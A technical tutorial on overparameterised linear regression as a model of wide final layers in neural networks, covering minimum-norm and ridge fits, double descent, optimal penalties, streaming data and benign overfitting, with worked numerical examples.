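# Overparameterised linear regression as a guide to wide final layers in neural networks

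## What a wide final layer computes

Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of features, with the weights chosen to minimise the sum of squared errors on a set of examples. The regression is overparameterised when it has more features than examples. Infinitely many sets of weights then usually fit every example exactly, so the data alone do not determine which to use. Belkin (2021) recounts in *Fit without fear* that statisticians mostly overlooked such fits when the data were noisy, and preferred to add a penalty that prevents them. Interest revived when large neural networks turned out to fit their training data exactly, including the noise, and still predict well on new data.

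Overparameterised linear regression is most closely linked to neural networks at their final layer, which is usually a linear map from features to outputs. Widening that layer means giving it more features. If only this layer is trained, using squared error, the theory of overparameterised regression describes it exactly. However, almost all of that theory assumes a fixed dataset, and it is much less clear how much of it applies to the many networks that have to learn from examples arriving one after another.

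### From features to a regression

Let x be an input and φ(x) the list of p numbers that the lower layers compute from it. These numbers are the features, and p is the width of the final layer. With a single output the layer computes

w·φ(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + … + w_pφ_p(x).

The features of n examples form the rows of an n × p matrix Φ, and their targets form a vector y. Training with squared error means finding the w that minimises ‖y − Φw‖². While the lower layers stay fixed, Φ is constant and the problem is linear regression, however nonlinear those layers are. Galashov, Da Costa and colleagues (2025) base a training method on this fact in *Closed-Form Last Layer Optimization*. They compute the last layer from a formula and take gradient steps only on the layers below. A constant offset can be included as one more feature that always equals 1.

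A layer with p features and k outputs has a p × k weight matrix W, with one column for each output. The total squared error is a sum over outputs, and each term depends on only one column. Extra outputs therefore add separate regressions on the same features. The ridge formula in *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (2026) shows this, since the same inverse matrix multiplies every column of targets. A layer with 2,048 features and 1,000 outputs has about two million weights, but it can fit arbitrary targets on only about 2,048 examples. Whether a layer can fit arbitrary targets on n examples depends on the ratio of p to n rather than the number of weights. For generic features, the interpolation threshold, where the model can just fit all the data, is at p = n.

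To adapt regression to classification, Galashov and colleagues give each class its own output, set the target to 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and predict the class with the largest output. Most classifiers train on cross-entropy instead, and the results below do not transfer to it directly. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes how the weights grow without limit and only their direction converges when losses of that type are used on data that a linear rule can separate.

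### Least squares, minimum norm and ridge

With fewer features than examples, and no feature redundant, there is one best set of weights, the least-squares solution:

ŵ = (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀy  (p < n).

With more features than examples ΦᵀΦ has no inverse. The standard choice is then the minimum-norm solution, the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights:

ŵ = Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹y  (p > n).

Both are cases of a single formula, ŵ = Φ⁺y, where Φ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of Φ. Ridge regression instead minimises ‖y − Φw‖² + λ‖w‖², with a penalty λ > 0 on large weights, and has a unique solution at any width:

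ŵ_λ = (ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹Φᵀy.

As λ shrinks to zero, the ridge solution tends to the minimum-norm one. For this reason Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, use the name "ridgeless" for minimum-norm regression. (They divide the squared error by n, so their λ is the one above divided by n.)

The singular value decomposition shows what these formulas do. It writes Φ as a sum of terms σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ. Each vᵢ is a direction in the p-dimensional space of features, each uᵢ is a pattern across the n examples, and σᵢ measures how strongly the examples vary along vᵢ. The directions are at right angles to one another, and at most n of them have a nonzero σᵢ. In these terms

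least squares and minimum norm: ŵ = Σ (1/σᵢ)(uᵢ·y) vᵢ

ridge: ŵ_λ = Σ [σᵢ²/(σᵢ² + λ)] (1/σᵢ)(uᵢ·y) vᵢ.

Because of the factor 1/σᵢ, a little noise in y produces a large weight in directions where the examples barely vary. Ridge regression multiplies each component by σᵢ²/(σᵢ² + λ), which is close to 1 when σᵢ² is much larger than λ and close to 0 when it is much smaller.

Stopping gradient descent early has much the same effect as ridge. In *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) show that with very small steps, starting from zero weights, the multiplier after a suitably scaled time t is 1 − exp(−tσᵢ²). They prove that at t = 1/λ the expected squared error of the weights is at most 1.69 times that of ridge, for any features.

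The same decomposition splits the prediction error. Let w* be the best possible weights and e the part of the training targets that even w* leaves unexplained. For a new input with features φ, the derivation in ICLR Blogposts' *Double Descent Demystified* gives the minimum-norm solution an error of

Σ (1/σᵢ)(φ·vᵢ)(uᵢ·e) − φ⊥·w*,

where φ⊥ is the part of φ at right angles to every training example. The sum is amplified noise. Small nonzero σᵢ are most likely near p = n, which is the source of the error peak in double descent. The last term is lost signal: the data contain no information about w* along φ⊥, and the minimum-norm solution sets the weight there to zero. It appears only when the examples do not span the whole feature space, and cleaner targets do nothing to reduce it.

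### Two examples and three features

A case small enough to solve by hand has n = 2 examples and p = 3 features. The first example has features (1, 0, 1) and target 3. The second has features (0, 1, 1) and target 0.

The matrix ΦΦᵀ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and multiplying its inverse by y gives (2, −1). The minimum-norm weights are therefore twice the first example minus the second:

ŵ = 2·(1, 0, 1) − (0, 1, 1) = (2, −1, 1).

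The weights (2, −1, 1) fit both targets, and their squares sum to 6. The direction (1, 1, −1) is at right angles to both examples, so adding c times this direction leaves both fits unchanged and raises the sum of squares to 6 + 3c². With c = 1 the weights are (3, 0, 0), which look simpler but have a sum of squares of 9.

For a new input with features (1, 1, 0), the minimum-norm weights predict 1 and the weights (3, 0, 0) predict 3. The training data don't show which is right. If (3, 0, 0) is the true rule, the minimum-norm prediction is off by 2, even though the data contain no noise. The whole error is lost signal. The input splits into (⅓, ⅓, ⅔), which is a third of the sum of the two examples, and a remainder (⅔, ⅔, −⅔), on which the training data don't determine the output. The input (1, 1, 2) is the sum of the examples, so it has no remainder and every exact fit predicts 3.

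The singular values here are √3, in the direction (1, 1, 2), and 1, in the direction (1, −1, 0). The minimum-norm weights are the sum of their components in these directions, (½, ½, 1) and (1½, −1½, 0). Ridge regression with λ = 1 multiplies the first component by three quarters and the second by half. The resulting weights are (1.125, −0.375, 0.75), which give fitted values of 1.875 and 0.375 for targets of 3 and 0.

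### The effect of the initial weights

Few people compute a final layer from these formulas. They run gradient descent, and where it ends depends on where it starts. One step, with step size η, is

w ← w + ηΦᵀ(y − Φw).

The change in the weights is always a weighted sum of the rows of Φ, which are the training examples' feature vectors, so training never changes the weights in a direction outside the span of those rows. If training starts from w = 0, the weights stay in that span, which contains only one exact fit, the minimum-norm solution. Hastie and colleagues state this result for gradient descent with small enough steps. Belkin adds that stochastic gradient descent, which uses one example or a small batch at a time, reaches the same solution in the overparameterised case even with a constant step size.

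From any other start, gradient descent ends at the exact fit closest to the initial weights. In the example, starting from (0, 0, 3) leads to (1, −2, 2). These weights still fit both targets exactly, but the prediction for (1, 1, 0) is now −1, further from the supposed truth than before.

Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, use the term "frozen subspace" for the directions without learning, and they calculate what these directions cost. In their model the inputs are random and Gaussian, a random linear rule with weights of variance s² produces the targets, and training starts from weights of variance s₀². With little noise and well-chosen regularisation, the error beyond the noise is about

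(s² + s₀²)(1 − n/p)  when p > n.

When p < n, the initial weights have no lasting effect. At p = 2n, initial weights as large as the true ones double the excess error. The fraction of weight directions that training leaves unchanged, 1 − n/p, grows with width, so poorly chosen initial weights increase the error more in a wide layer than in a narrow one. This increase does not appear in the training error.

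The simplest remedy is to start the final layer at zero. Galashov and colleagues compared zero with three standard random initialisations and found that zero worked best, though their method also trained the lower layers. A ridge penalty also works, given time. *Closed-Form Linear-Probe Dataset Distillation for Pre-trained Vision Models* (2026) gives a short proof that gradient descent on the penalised loss, started at zero, converges to the ridge formula. The same algebra covers other starting points, because the penalty multiplies the leftover weights in frozen directions by 1 − ηλ at each step. With ηλ = 0.0001, halving them takes about 6,900 steps. Experiments on deep linear networks in *Minnorm training* (2018) confirm that these leftover weights cause the harm, because a training method that decays them eventually matched a model from which the experimenters had removed them by hand.

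### Frozen and moving features

Everything so far holds Φ fixed. One way to get fixed features is to freeze the lower layers of a trained network. Another is to use random features, produced by applying a fixed random matrix and then a nonlinearity. Belkin discusses random Fourier features, in which each feature is a wave of random frequency and training sets only the coefficients of the waves. This is a neural network with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights never change. Its width p can be chosen freely, which makes it well suited to studying the effect of p. As p grows, the minimum-norm fit approaches the smoothest exact fit by a particular measure of smoothness. Advani and Saxe observe that once such a layer has more units than training examples, further units only add frozen directions and do not let the network learn more complex functions.

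If the lower layers also train, the features in Φ change from step to step. The formulas still give the best final layer for the current features, but the span of the examples shifts, so a frozen direction may not stay frozen. Hastie and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their theory, which takes the features as given, and warn that learning them could significantly change how exact fits behave.

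### Four ways for the data to arrive

The supply of examples can also vary. Throughout, n is the number of examples used in the current fit, which depends on the setting.

| Setting | Use of examples | Sample size n | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dataset | Many passes over the same examples | Size of the dataset | Constant |
| One-pass stream | Each example once, on arrival | Grows with time | Constant |
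| Stream with replay | New examples mixed with stored old ones | New examples plus the buffer | Constant or changing |
| Stream with drift | Each example on arrival, or a recent window | Examples that still count in the fit | Changing |

In a one-pass stream, each gradient step uses a fresh example. Advani and Saxe point out that such a step is an unbiased step towards lower error on new data, so training for too long is impossible. This argument doesn't cover a rule that re-solves the whole regression after every example. That rule gives exactly the fixed-dataset solution at each moment, so it has to pass through p = n as n grows.

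Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, measured how far apart the first two settings are for whole networks. They trained image classifiers on 50,000 examples for 100 passes, and trained identical copies for the same number of steps on 5 million fresh examples. Across 500 randomly drawn architectures, the test errors, measured as one minus the probability assigned to the correct class, were often within 3 percentage points of each other. This is encouraging for carrying results from one setting to the other, but the comparison stops once training error on the fixed dataset reaches 1%. They also expect a lasting gap in plain classification error when labels are noisy and the network fits them all, which is the case the regression theory is about. They expect this gap because the network trained on fresh data approaches the best possible classifier, while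 the other reproduces the noise.

Replay brings back the problem of too few examples. In *Heads collapse, features stay*, Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) trained image networks on sequences of tasks while keeping a buffer of old examples. A small buffer kept the old classes linearly separable in the features, but the network's own final layer still lost accuracy on them, and this gap closed only when the buffer held nearly all the old data. They give the same explanation as in the worked example, that many final layers fit the few stored examples perfectly and most of them are wrong on the rest of the old data.

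Drift can mean new kinds of input for the same outputs, or new outputs. Its usual symptom is catastrophic forgetting, in which learning later data reduces accuracy on earlier data. Experiments in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Streaming Generative and Predictive Learning via Stateful Replay* (2025) found heavy forgetting when the stream moved between distinct groups of data, such as different pairs of digits, and replay cut it by a factor of two to three. On streams ordered only by time, average forgetting was close to zero with or without replay. Linear regression is also the main theoretical model of forgetting. *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that most recent theory of forgetting concerns linear models and leaves more complex ones largely unexplored.

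Some of the fixed-dataset results also apply when examples arrive in a stream. The argument about frozen directions is purely algebraic, so it holds for plain gradient steps on any sequence of examples, as long as the features are frozen and there is no penalty. After 500 one-pass steps on single examples, a layer of width 2,000 still has its initial weights in at least 1,500 directions. Results about prediction error also require independent examples from the same distribution as future inputs. It is an open question which of these prediction-error results still hold, and with what value of n, when each example is used only once, some examples come from a buffer, or the examples no longer resemble the data that the layer will receive next.

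## Width, sample size and the ridge penalty on a fixed dataset

The theory of prediction error is simplest when the dataset is fixed and the features are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose each target is w*·φ plus noise of variance σ², and the squares of the true weights w* sum to r², the signal strength. (With a subscript, σᵢ is still a singular value.) *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) proves formulas for this model's prediction error that are exact at any finite n and p. The formulas include the noise in the new target, so subtracting σ² gives the excess risk.

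### Excess risk at each width

Because the features are uncorrelated and have unit variance, the excess risk is the average of ‖ŵ − w*‖², the squared distance between the fitted and the true weights. When p < n, least squares gives

ŵ − w* = (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀe,

where e is the noise in the training targets. Averaging the squared length over the noise leaves σ² times the trace of (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹, the sum of its diagonal entries. For Gaussian features the average of this inverse is the identity matrix divided by n − p − 1, so

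excess risk = σ²p/(n − p − 1)  when p < n − 1.

When p > n, the error also includes lost signal, the part of w* at right angles to all n examples. The examples span a random n-dimensional subspace of a p-dimensional space. On average this subspace captures a fraction n/p of the squared length of w*, which leaves r²(1 − n/p). The amplified noise is σ² times the trace of (ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹, and the earlier calculation applies with n and p swapped. The two parts are at right angles, so their squares add:

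excess risk = r²(1 − n/p) + σ²n/(p − n − 1)  when p > n + 1.

The average error is infinite at p = n − 1, n and n + 1, although the error for any single dataset is finite. The table uses n = 100, r² = 1 and σ² = 0.25. Its last column is for the best ridge penalty, derived below, and comes from a large-sample formula in Hastie and colleagues.

| Width p | Lost signal | Amplified noise | Excess risk, no penalty | Excess risk, best ridge penalty |
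|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| 90 | 0 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 0.35 |
| 110 | 0.09 | 2.78 | 2.87 | 0.43 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

The null predictor, which always predicts zero, has an excess risk of r² = 1, so widths of 90 and 110 do much worse than it. At a width of 1,000 the layer is almost the null predictor. It still fits all 100 examples exactly, but having so many features lets it do so with tiny weights. Their squares sum to about 0.13, compared with 1 for the true weights. Hastie and colleagues show that past the threshold the minimum-norm fit beats the null predictor only if r² exceeds σ² and p/n exceeds r²/(r² − σ²), which here means more than about 133 features. The best width past the threshold is close to 200, where the excess risk is still three times that at a width of 50.

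The table is unfavourable to wide layers because r² stays the same as p grows, so extra features add no information and only spread the same signal across more features. Belkin and colleagues also study a layer that receives p features chosen at random from a fixed pool of D relevant ones. The signal in the missing features then acts as additional noise. With D = 200 and the other numbers unchanged, the excess risk is 1.77 at 50 features, 1.52 at 150 and 0.75 at 200, so the full width is best. They prove that this holds whenever r²/σ² is larger than D/(D − n − 1), which is about 2 here. In another example, they add the most useful features first, and the best width is then no larger than n.

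When the first few features are informative, the error falls at first, rises as p approaches n, and falls again once p exceeds n. This pattern has been called double descent since 2019, but the peak was known earlier. Kuzborskij, Szepesvári and colleagues (2021), in *On the Role of Optimization in Double Descent*, trace it to work on minimum-norm fits from 1989, and Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020), in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, describe later studies that found it on real data.

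### Why the error peaks near p = n

Each term in the formula for amplified noise, Σ (1/σᵢ)(φ·vᵢ)(uᵢ·e), is a product of three factors. 1/σᵢ is large if the training examples barely vary along the direction vᵢ, and φ·vᵢ is large if the new input varies along it. uᵢ·e is large if the errors of the best possible weights on the training targets line up with uᵢ, the direction corresponding to vᵢ. When all three are large, the layer has to extrapolate along a direction in which the training examples barely vary and it has mostly fitted noise.

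The tutorial from ICLR Blogposts tested this account by removing one factor at a time while varying the number of training examples. In one test, the experimenters deleted singular values below a cutoff. In another, they projected the test features onto the leading directions of the training features to remove the overlap with new inputs. In a third, they removed the misfit by replacing every target with the prediction of a linear model fitted to the whole dataset. Each change alone eliminated the peak on synthetic data and on three real datasets, which covered house prices, diabetes and life expectancy. A smooth pattern that no linear combination of the features can represent has the same effect as random noise, so the peak can appear even with clean labels if the final layer's features miss part of the target.

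Small singular values are the factor that depends on width. *Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon* (McKelvey, 2023) shows that, with n examples and p features, adding a feature can never raise the smallest singular value while p < n and can never lower it once p ≥ n, whether or not the features are Gaussian. For independent features, the squared smallest singular value divided by n is roughly (√(p/n) − 1)². With 100 examples, this is about 0.002 at a width of 110 and 0.17 at a width of 200, so noise along the direction with the smallest singular value contributes about 70 times as much to the squared error at the smaller width.

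Gradient descent can also produce a peak if it stops before it converges. It learns slowly along directions with small singular values, so after a fixed number of steps, the remaining errors in those directions are largest when p is near n. Kuzborskij and colleagues prove a bound on the excess risk in which this unfinished learning is the only source of a peak when the targets are noise-free. Their simulation with 20 noise-free examples and up to 100 features also showed a peak. A peak in an experiment therefore does not prove that the labels are noisy, and longer training may remove it.

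### When more examples raise the error

Adding training examples at a fixed width also moves the layer towards the threshold. Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, studied 1,000 features with signal strength r² = 1 and noise variance σ² = 0.01. The exact formulas give an excess risk of 0.51 with 500 examples and 0.19 with 900. The risk rises to 1.11 with 990 examples, which is worse than the null predictor, and falls to 0.10 with 1,100. Averages over 50 simulated datasets followed the theoretical curve closely.

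Each new example reduces the lost signal because it adds a direction to the span. But as the number of examples approaches the layer's width, less of each new example lies in that direction. When a layer of width 1,000 has 990 examples, only about 1% of the next example's squared length lies outside their span. The layer has to fit the new example's noise using that small component alone, which requires large weights. The rule that re-solves the regression after every streamed example runs into the resulting peak in error.

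Features of unequal strength can produce several peaks. Liang, Rakhlin and Zhai (2020), in *On the Multiple Descent of Minimum-Norm Interpolants and Restricted Lower Isometry*, studied exact fits with kernels, which behave like layers of infinite width. For inputs with d coordinates, their bound on the noise term is high when n is near d, d², d³ and so on, and low in between. These are roughly the numbers of linear, quadratic and cubic terms in the inputs, so each peak occurs where the data can just determine one more group of features. The result is an upper bound, but their simulations had peaks in the same places. A layer with far more features than the dataset has examples can therefore still be close to a threshold, because the threshold depends on the number of strong features.

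### The best ridge penalty

Ridge regression replaces the factor 1/σᵢ with σᵢ/(σᵢ² + λ), which is never larger than 1/(2√λ). This limits how much the fit can amplify noise in any direction, but the penalty also shrinks the signal.

For independent Gaussian features the best compromise has a simple form. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, write the excess risk as the average over datasets of

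Σ [(r²/p)λ² + σ²sᵢ] / (sᵢ + λ)²,

where sᵢ = σᵢ² and the sum covers all p directions, with sᵢ = 0 for those that the examples do not reach. The part with λ² is shrunken or lost signal and the other part is noise. The derivative of each term with respect to λ has the same sign as (r²/p)λ − σ² when sᵢ is positive, and is zero when sᵢ is zero. Every direction therefore has its minimum at the same penalty:

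λ = σ²p/r².

The best ridge penalty is the noise variance divided by the average squared weight. It grows in proportion to the width, so a penalty tuned for a narrow layer is too weak for a wide one with features of the same scale. It doesn't depend on the sample size n if the loss sums the squared errors rather than averaging them.

In the table, the best penalty ranges from 12.5 at 50 features to 250 at 1,000. At 110 features, the best penalty cuts the excess risk from 2.87 to 0.43 and removes the peak. At 1,000 features it barely changes the excess risk, because most of the error is lost signal, which no penalty can recover. In the example with 1,000 features and little noise, the best penalty is 10. With that penalty, the excess risk falls from about 0.15 at 900 examples to 0.10 at 990, compared with 1.11 for the unpenalised fit at 990.

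Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, with the best ridge penalty or any larger one, an extra example never raises the expected error. At the best penalty, this holds because the excess risk is the average of Σ σ²/(sᵢ + λ), where the sᵢ are the squared singular values of Φ, and adding a row to Φ cannot reduce any of them. They also prove that a wider layer is never worse when the layer receives a random p-dimensional projection of a larger Gaussian input and each width uses its best penalty.

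These guarantees rely on features of equal variance. For correlated Gaussian features, the paper only conjectures, with numerical support, that more data never increases test error. It gives a counterexample with non-Gaussian features and noise that varies with the input. In its experiments, a tuned penalty also removed the peak for random-feature classifiers and convolutional networks.

With a tuned ridge penalty, the widest layer is not always best. In one model from Hastie and colleagues, the features are independent and each new one adds less information than the last. The best width for tuned ridge regression was close to p = n, where the unpenalised fit is worst. If the error peaks at p = n, making the layer much wider without a penalty may therefore give worse results than keeping the width and adding one.

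### Choosing the penalty from the data

In practice r² and σ² are unknown, so the penalty has to come from the data. Leave-one-out cross-validation fits the layer n times, omitting a different example each time, and averages the squared errors on the omitted examples. One then picks the λ with the lowest average. Linear regression does not need the n separate fits. With K = ΦΦᵀ + λI, the error on example i when it is left out is exactly

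[K⁻¹y]ᵢ / [K⁻¹]ᵢᵢ,

so one matrix inverse gives all n errors. Hastie and colleagues show that the formula also works at λ = 0 when p > n. The more familiar version divides each training error by a correction factor, and there it breaks down, because both numbers are zero for an exact fit.

The two examples from the previous section, with features (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) and targets 3 and 0, illustrate the shortcut. At λ = 0, the vector K⁻¹y is (2, −1) and both diagonal entries of K⁻¹ are ⅔, so the left-out errors are 3 and −1.5. Refitting by hand gives the same errors. Without the first example, the minimum-norm weights are all zero, and the prediction for it misses by 3. Without the second, the weights are (1.5, 0, 1.5), which predict 1.5 where the target is 0. The mean squared left-out error is 5.6, although the training error is zero. The left-out error is 5 at λ = 1 and falls towards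 4.5 as λ grows, so with only these two examples, minimising it over λ would lead to the null predictor.

Hastie and colleagues prove that, when the features are independent and the true weights have no preferred direction, the penalty chosen by cross-validation gives the same error as the best possible penalty in the limit of large n and p. The method assumes that future inputs resemble the held-out examples.

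### When a wider layer predicts better

So far, each feature has carried its own separate part of the target. In a real network, many features probably respond to the same few properties of the input. Hastie and colleagues model this with d hidden variables z. The target is θ·z plus noise, and feature j is a noisy measurement of the hidden variables, φⱼ = wⱼ·z + uⱼ, where the uⱼ are independent noise. An extra feature adds no new part of the target to learn, but it gives another measurement of z. In their simulations with 20 hidden variables, the error fell steadily past p = n and was lowest in the limit of infinite width.

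*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) gives the simplest case, in which every feature is the target plus independent noise of variance 1. The average of p such features estimates the target with noise variance 1/p, so adding features always improves this estimate. A linear fit to the same features still shows double descent, with a peak in test error near p = n.

Noise in the features also reduces the need for a penalty. In the hidden-variable model, the terms uⱼ add about p to every diagonal entry of ΦΦᵀ when the layer is very wide, and a ridge penalty of λ = p would do the same. Hastie and colleagues found that at large widths the best explicit penalty was zero, even with noisy targets, whereas for independent features the best penalty is always positive and grows with p. The two models give different answers for both width and penalty, so the number of features alone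 doesn't determine the best choice of either. Both choices also depend on how the feature variance and the signal are spread over directions, which effective rank helps to measure.

Random features can behave like independent features or roughly like the hidden-variable model, depending on the nonlinearity and the target. Hastie and colleagues write the features as φ(Wz), where W is a fixed random matrix and φ is the nonlinearity. If φ has no constant or linear part, and the target is a sum of these features with random weights, the limiting error is the same as for independent features, and an extremely wide model approaches the null predictor. If φ has a linear part and the target depends linearly on z, each feature is a measurement of z plus a remainder that acts much like noise, as in the hidden-variable model. Mei and Montanari later derived the full error curve for nonlinear random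 features.

The most favourable result for width comes from Simon, Karkada and colleagues (2023) in *More is Better in Modern Machine Learning*. They show that for random-feature regression with a tuned ridge penalty, more features and more examples both reduce the test error, so an infinitely wide layer is better than any finite one. The target stays the same as the layer widens, unlike in the table above, where it changed with p. Each new random feature therefore improves the approximation to a fixed infinite-width model. They also show that for a large class of tasks, in which the strength of the signal falls as a power law from one direction to the next, near-optimal test error requires a training error far below the test error. On these tasks, a penalty heavy enough to leave substantial training error would be a mistake. The theorem doesn't weigh the reduction in error from each doubling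 of width against the extra computation it requires.

### The dispute over counting parameters

Some researchers doubt that double descent reveals anything new about complexity. In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) argue that the horizontal axis of the usual plot combines two different quantities. Each extra feature adds a weight for the data to determine until p = n, after which the data can determine only n combinations of weights. The minimum-norm fit is then equivalent to ordinary least squares on the n directions in which the training features vary. Further features improve these directions but do not increase their number.

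They separated the two quantities in an experiment with random Fourier features on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. With the surplus features held constant, the error followed the classical U shape as they increased the number of fitted directions. With the number of directions held constant, the error only fell as they added surplus features. By changing when they switched from one kind of increase to the other, they could move the peak, remove it or create several. A second descent appeared even in models that never fitted the training data exactly. *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) reaches a similar view by adding pure-noise examples to the data, which produced double descent in models with fewer features than examples. The paper concludes that shrinkage of the weights causes the second descent, whether or not the model is overparameterised.

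Curth and colleagues propose replacing p with an effective number of parameters. Each prediction of a linear fit is a weighted sum of the training targets, and their measure is n times the sum of the squares of those weights, averaged over new inputs. In the Gaussian model it equals n/σ² times the amplified noise. For the five widths in the table it is about 102, 1,000, 1,111, 101 and 11, so by this measure the layer with 1,000 features is the simplest, at 11. When Curth and colleagues plotted their test errors against this measure, they got ordinary U-shaped curves.

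The Gaussian model also shows a weakness in the argument. Since the measure is proportional to the noise part of the error, it must peak where that part peaks, so plotting the error against it will tend to hide the peak. *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (2026) objects more generally that measures of this kind rule out double descent by construction. It proposes a measure based on the similarity of features, which keeps rising as a model gains features. With this measure, the second descent remained for random Fourier features. The paper accepts part of the criticism. In a well-known experiment with neural networks on the same digits, the method of initialisation changed between small and large networks, and the second descent began exactly where the method changed. The paper still found double descent when it used one method throughout.

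Both sides agree on the errors. Someone building a layer chooses p and λ, and the effective number of parameters is known only after the fit, so the plot against width is still the more useful guide. Separating the two quantities does help explain why extra width can be safe while extra fitted directions are not. It also helps explain why statisticians overlooked the second descent. Patil and Du (2024) point out in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* that the classical count of degrees of freedom concerns errors at the training inputs with fresh noise. At those inputs, every exact fit predicts the old target, so its error is the same at any width.

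The peak also appears when the lower layers train. In *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024), networks with one hidden layer learned to tell cats from dogs, and both the test error and the effective number of parameters showed double descent as the layer widened. But according to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models or vision transformers improve with size, perhaps because early stopping and stochastic gradient descent suppress it. The regression theory supports this explanation, at least for early stopping, because early stopping shrinks the weights in much the same way as the ridge penalty that removes the peak.

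## Measuring whether the features make interpolation harmless

A wide layer can fit noisy targets exactly and still predict well if its features vary strongly along a few directions that carry the signal and weakly along a great many others. In the ideal case, called benign overfitting, the excess risk of the exact fit goes to zero as the sample size grows. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) worked out which feature covariances allow this for the minimum-norm solution in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*.

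### The two effective ranks

The eigenvectors of the features' covariance matrix are directions at right angles to one another. Let μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ … ≥ μ_p be the variances along them. These describe the whole distribution of inputs, whereas the squared singular values sᵢ describe one dataset. Now split the directions into the k strongest and a tail, and let T_k = μ_{k+1} + … + μ_p be the total variance of the tail. The effective ranks are

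r_k = T_k / μ_{k+1}  and  R_k = T_k² / (μ_{k+1}² + … + μ_p²).

Both r_k and R_k count the directions in the tail, giving less weight to weak ones. For a tail of 1,000 directions with equal variance, both are 1,000. If one of those directions has 100 times the variance of the others, r_k falls to 11 and R_k to 110.

The theorem places the split at the smallest k for which r_k is at least bn, where b is a constant. If this k is below a certain fraction of n, the noise part of the excess risk is, up to constant factors in both directions,

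σ²(k/n + n/R_k).

If k is larger, or no split qualifies, the excess risk is at least a constant fraction of σ².

The term k/n is the usual error from estimating k weights from n examples, so there must be few strong directions. The term n/R_k is the error from spreading the noise in n targets over the tail, which must therefore contain many more than n directions. If it contains only somewhat more than n, their variances must also be nearly equal. The condition on r_k rules out a tail that one direction dominates. A separate bound covers the signal, and it is small only if r₀, the total variance divided by the largest variance in any direction, is small compared with n.

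The proof depends on the matrix ΦΦᵀ, which the minimum-norm formula inverts. Each diagonal entry of the tail's contribution to this matrix is the squared length of one example's tail features, which is close to T_k. The off-diagonal entries average zero, and when r_k is much larger than n they are too small to matter. The tail therefore acts like a ridge penalty of T_k, as the noise in the features did in the hidden-variable model. *Benign overfitting in ridge regression* (Tsigler and Bartlett, 2020) extends the theorem to layers with an explicit ridge penalty λ, for which the total penalty is λ + T_k.

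Bartlett and colleagues assume that the features are linear mixtures of independent variables without heavy tails, but a real network's features are not. Tsigler and Bartlett drop the independence assumption for their main bound, which requires only that the contribution of the spectrum's tail to ΦΦᵀ, plus any penalty, has a small condition number. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) reaches the same condition for the minimum-norm solution, but shows that Gaussian and non-Gaussian features can behave very differently when the exact fit minimises another norm, such as the sum of absolute weights.

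### Ten strong directions and 100,000 weak ones

With n = 100 examples, 10 directions of variance 1 and 100,000 directions of variance 0.0001, r_k is 11 at k = 9 and 100,000 at k = 10, so the split falls at k = 10 for any reasonable b. The tail has a total variance of 10 and acts like a ridge penalty of about 10. Each strong direction has a squared singular value of about 100, so the fit keeps 100/(100 + 10), or about 0.91, of the strong signal. Noise adds σ²(10/100 + 100/100,000), or about 0.10σ², to the error.

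Since the theorem leaves its constants unspecified, these figures are only a guide. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, use a closed-form approximation that gives actual values. One first solves for the number κ that satisfies

Σ μᵢ/(μᵢ + κ) + λ/κ = n.

The fit then keeps a fraction Lᵢ = μᵢ/(μᵢ + κ) of the signal in direction i, and

excess risk ≈ [Σ (1 − Lᵢ)²μᵢwᵢ*² + σ²] · n/(n − Σ Lᵢ²) − σ².

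In the example, κ is 0.11, the strong directions keep 0.90 of their signal, and the noise adds 0.09σ² to the test error. The table gives the formula's results for several tails, with all the signal in the 10 strong directions, a signal strength of 1 and σ² = 0.25.

| Tail added to the 10 strong directions | Signal kept | Noise cost | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.11σ² | 0.028 |
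| 100 directions of variance 0.1 | 0.99 | 10σ² | 2.5 |
| 1,000 directions of variance 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.20σ² | 0.059 |
| 100,000 directions of variance 0.0001 | 0.90 | 0.09σ² | 0.033 |
| 100,000 directions of variance 1 | 0.001 | 0.001σ² | 1.00 |

The three middle tails all have a total variance of 10. With only 100 directions in the tail, the layer has 110 features for 100 examples, which puts it at the double descent peak. With 100,000 tail directions, it fits every noisy target exactly and predicts almost as well as a regression on the 10 strong features alone. The last row is the equal-variance case from the previous section, in which noise adds almost no error but the layer has become the null predictor. If each weak direction is a separate feature, the routine preprocessing step of rescaling every feature to unit variance turns the fourth row into the fifth.

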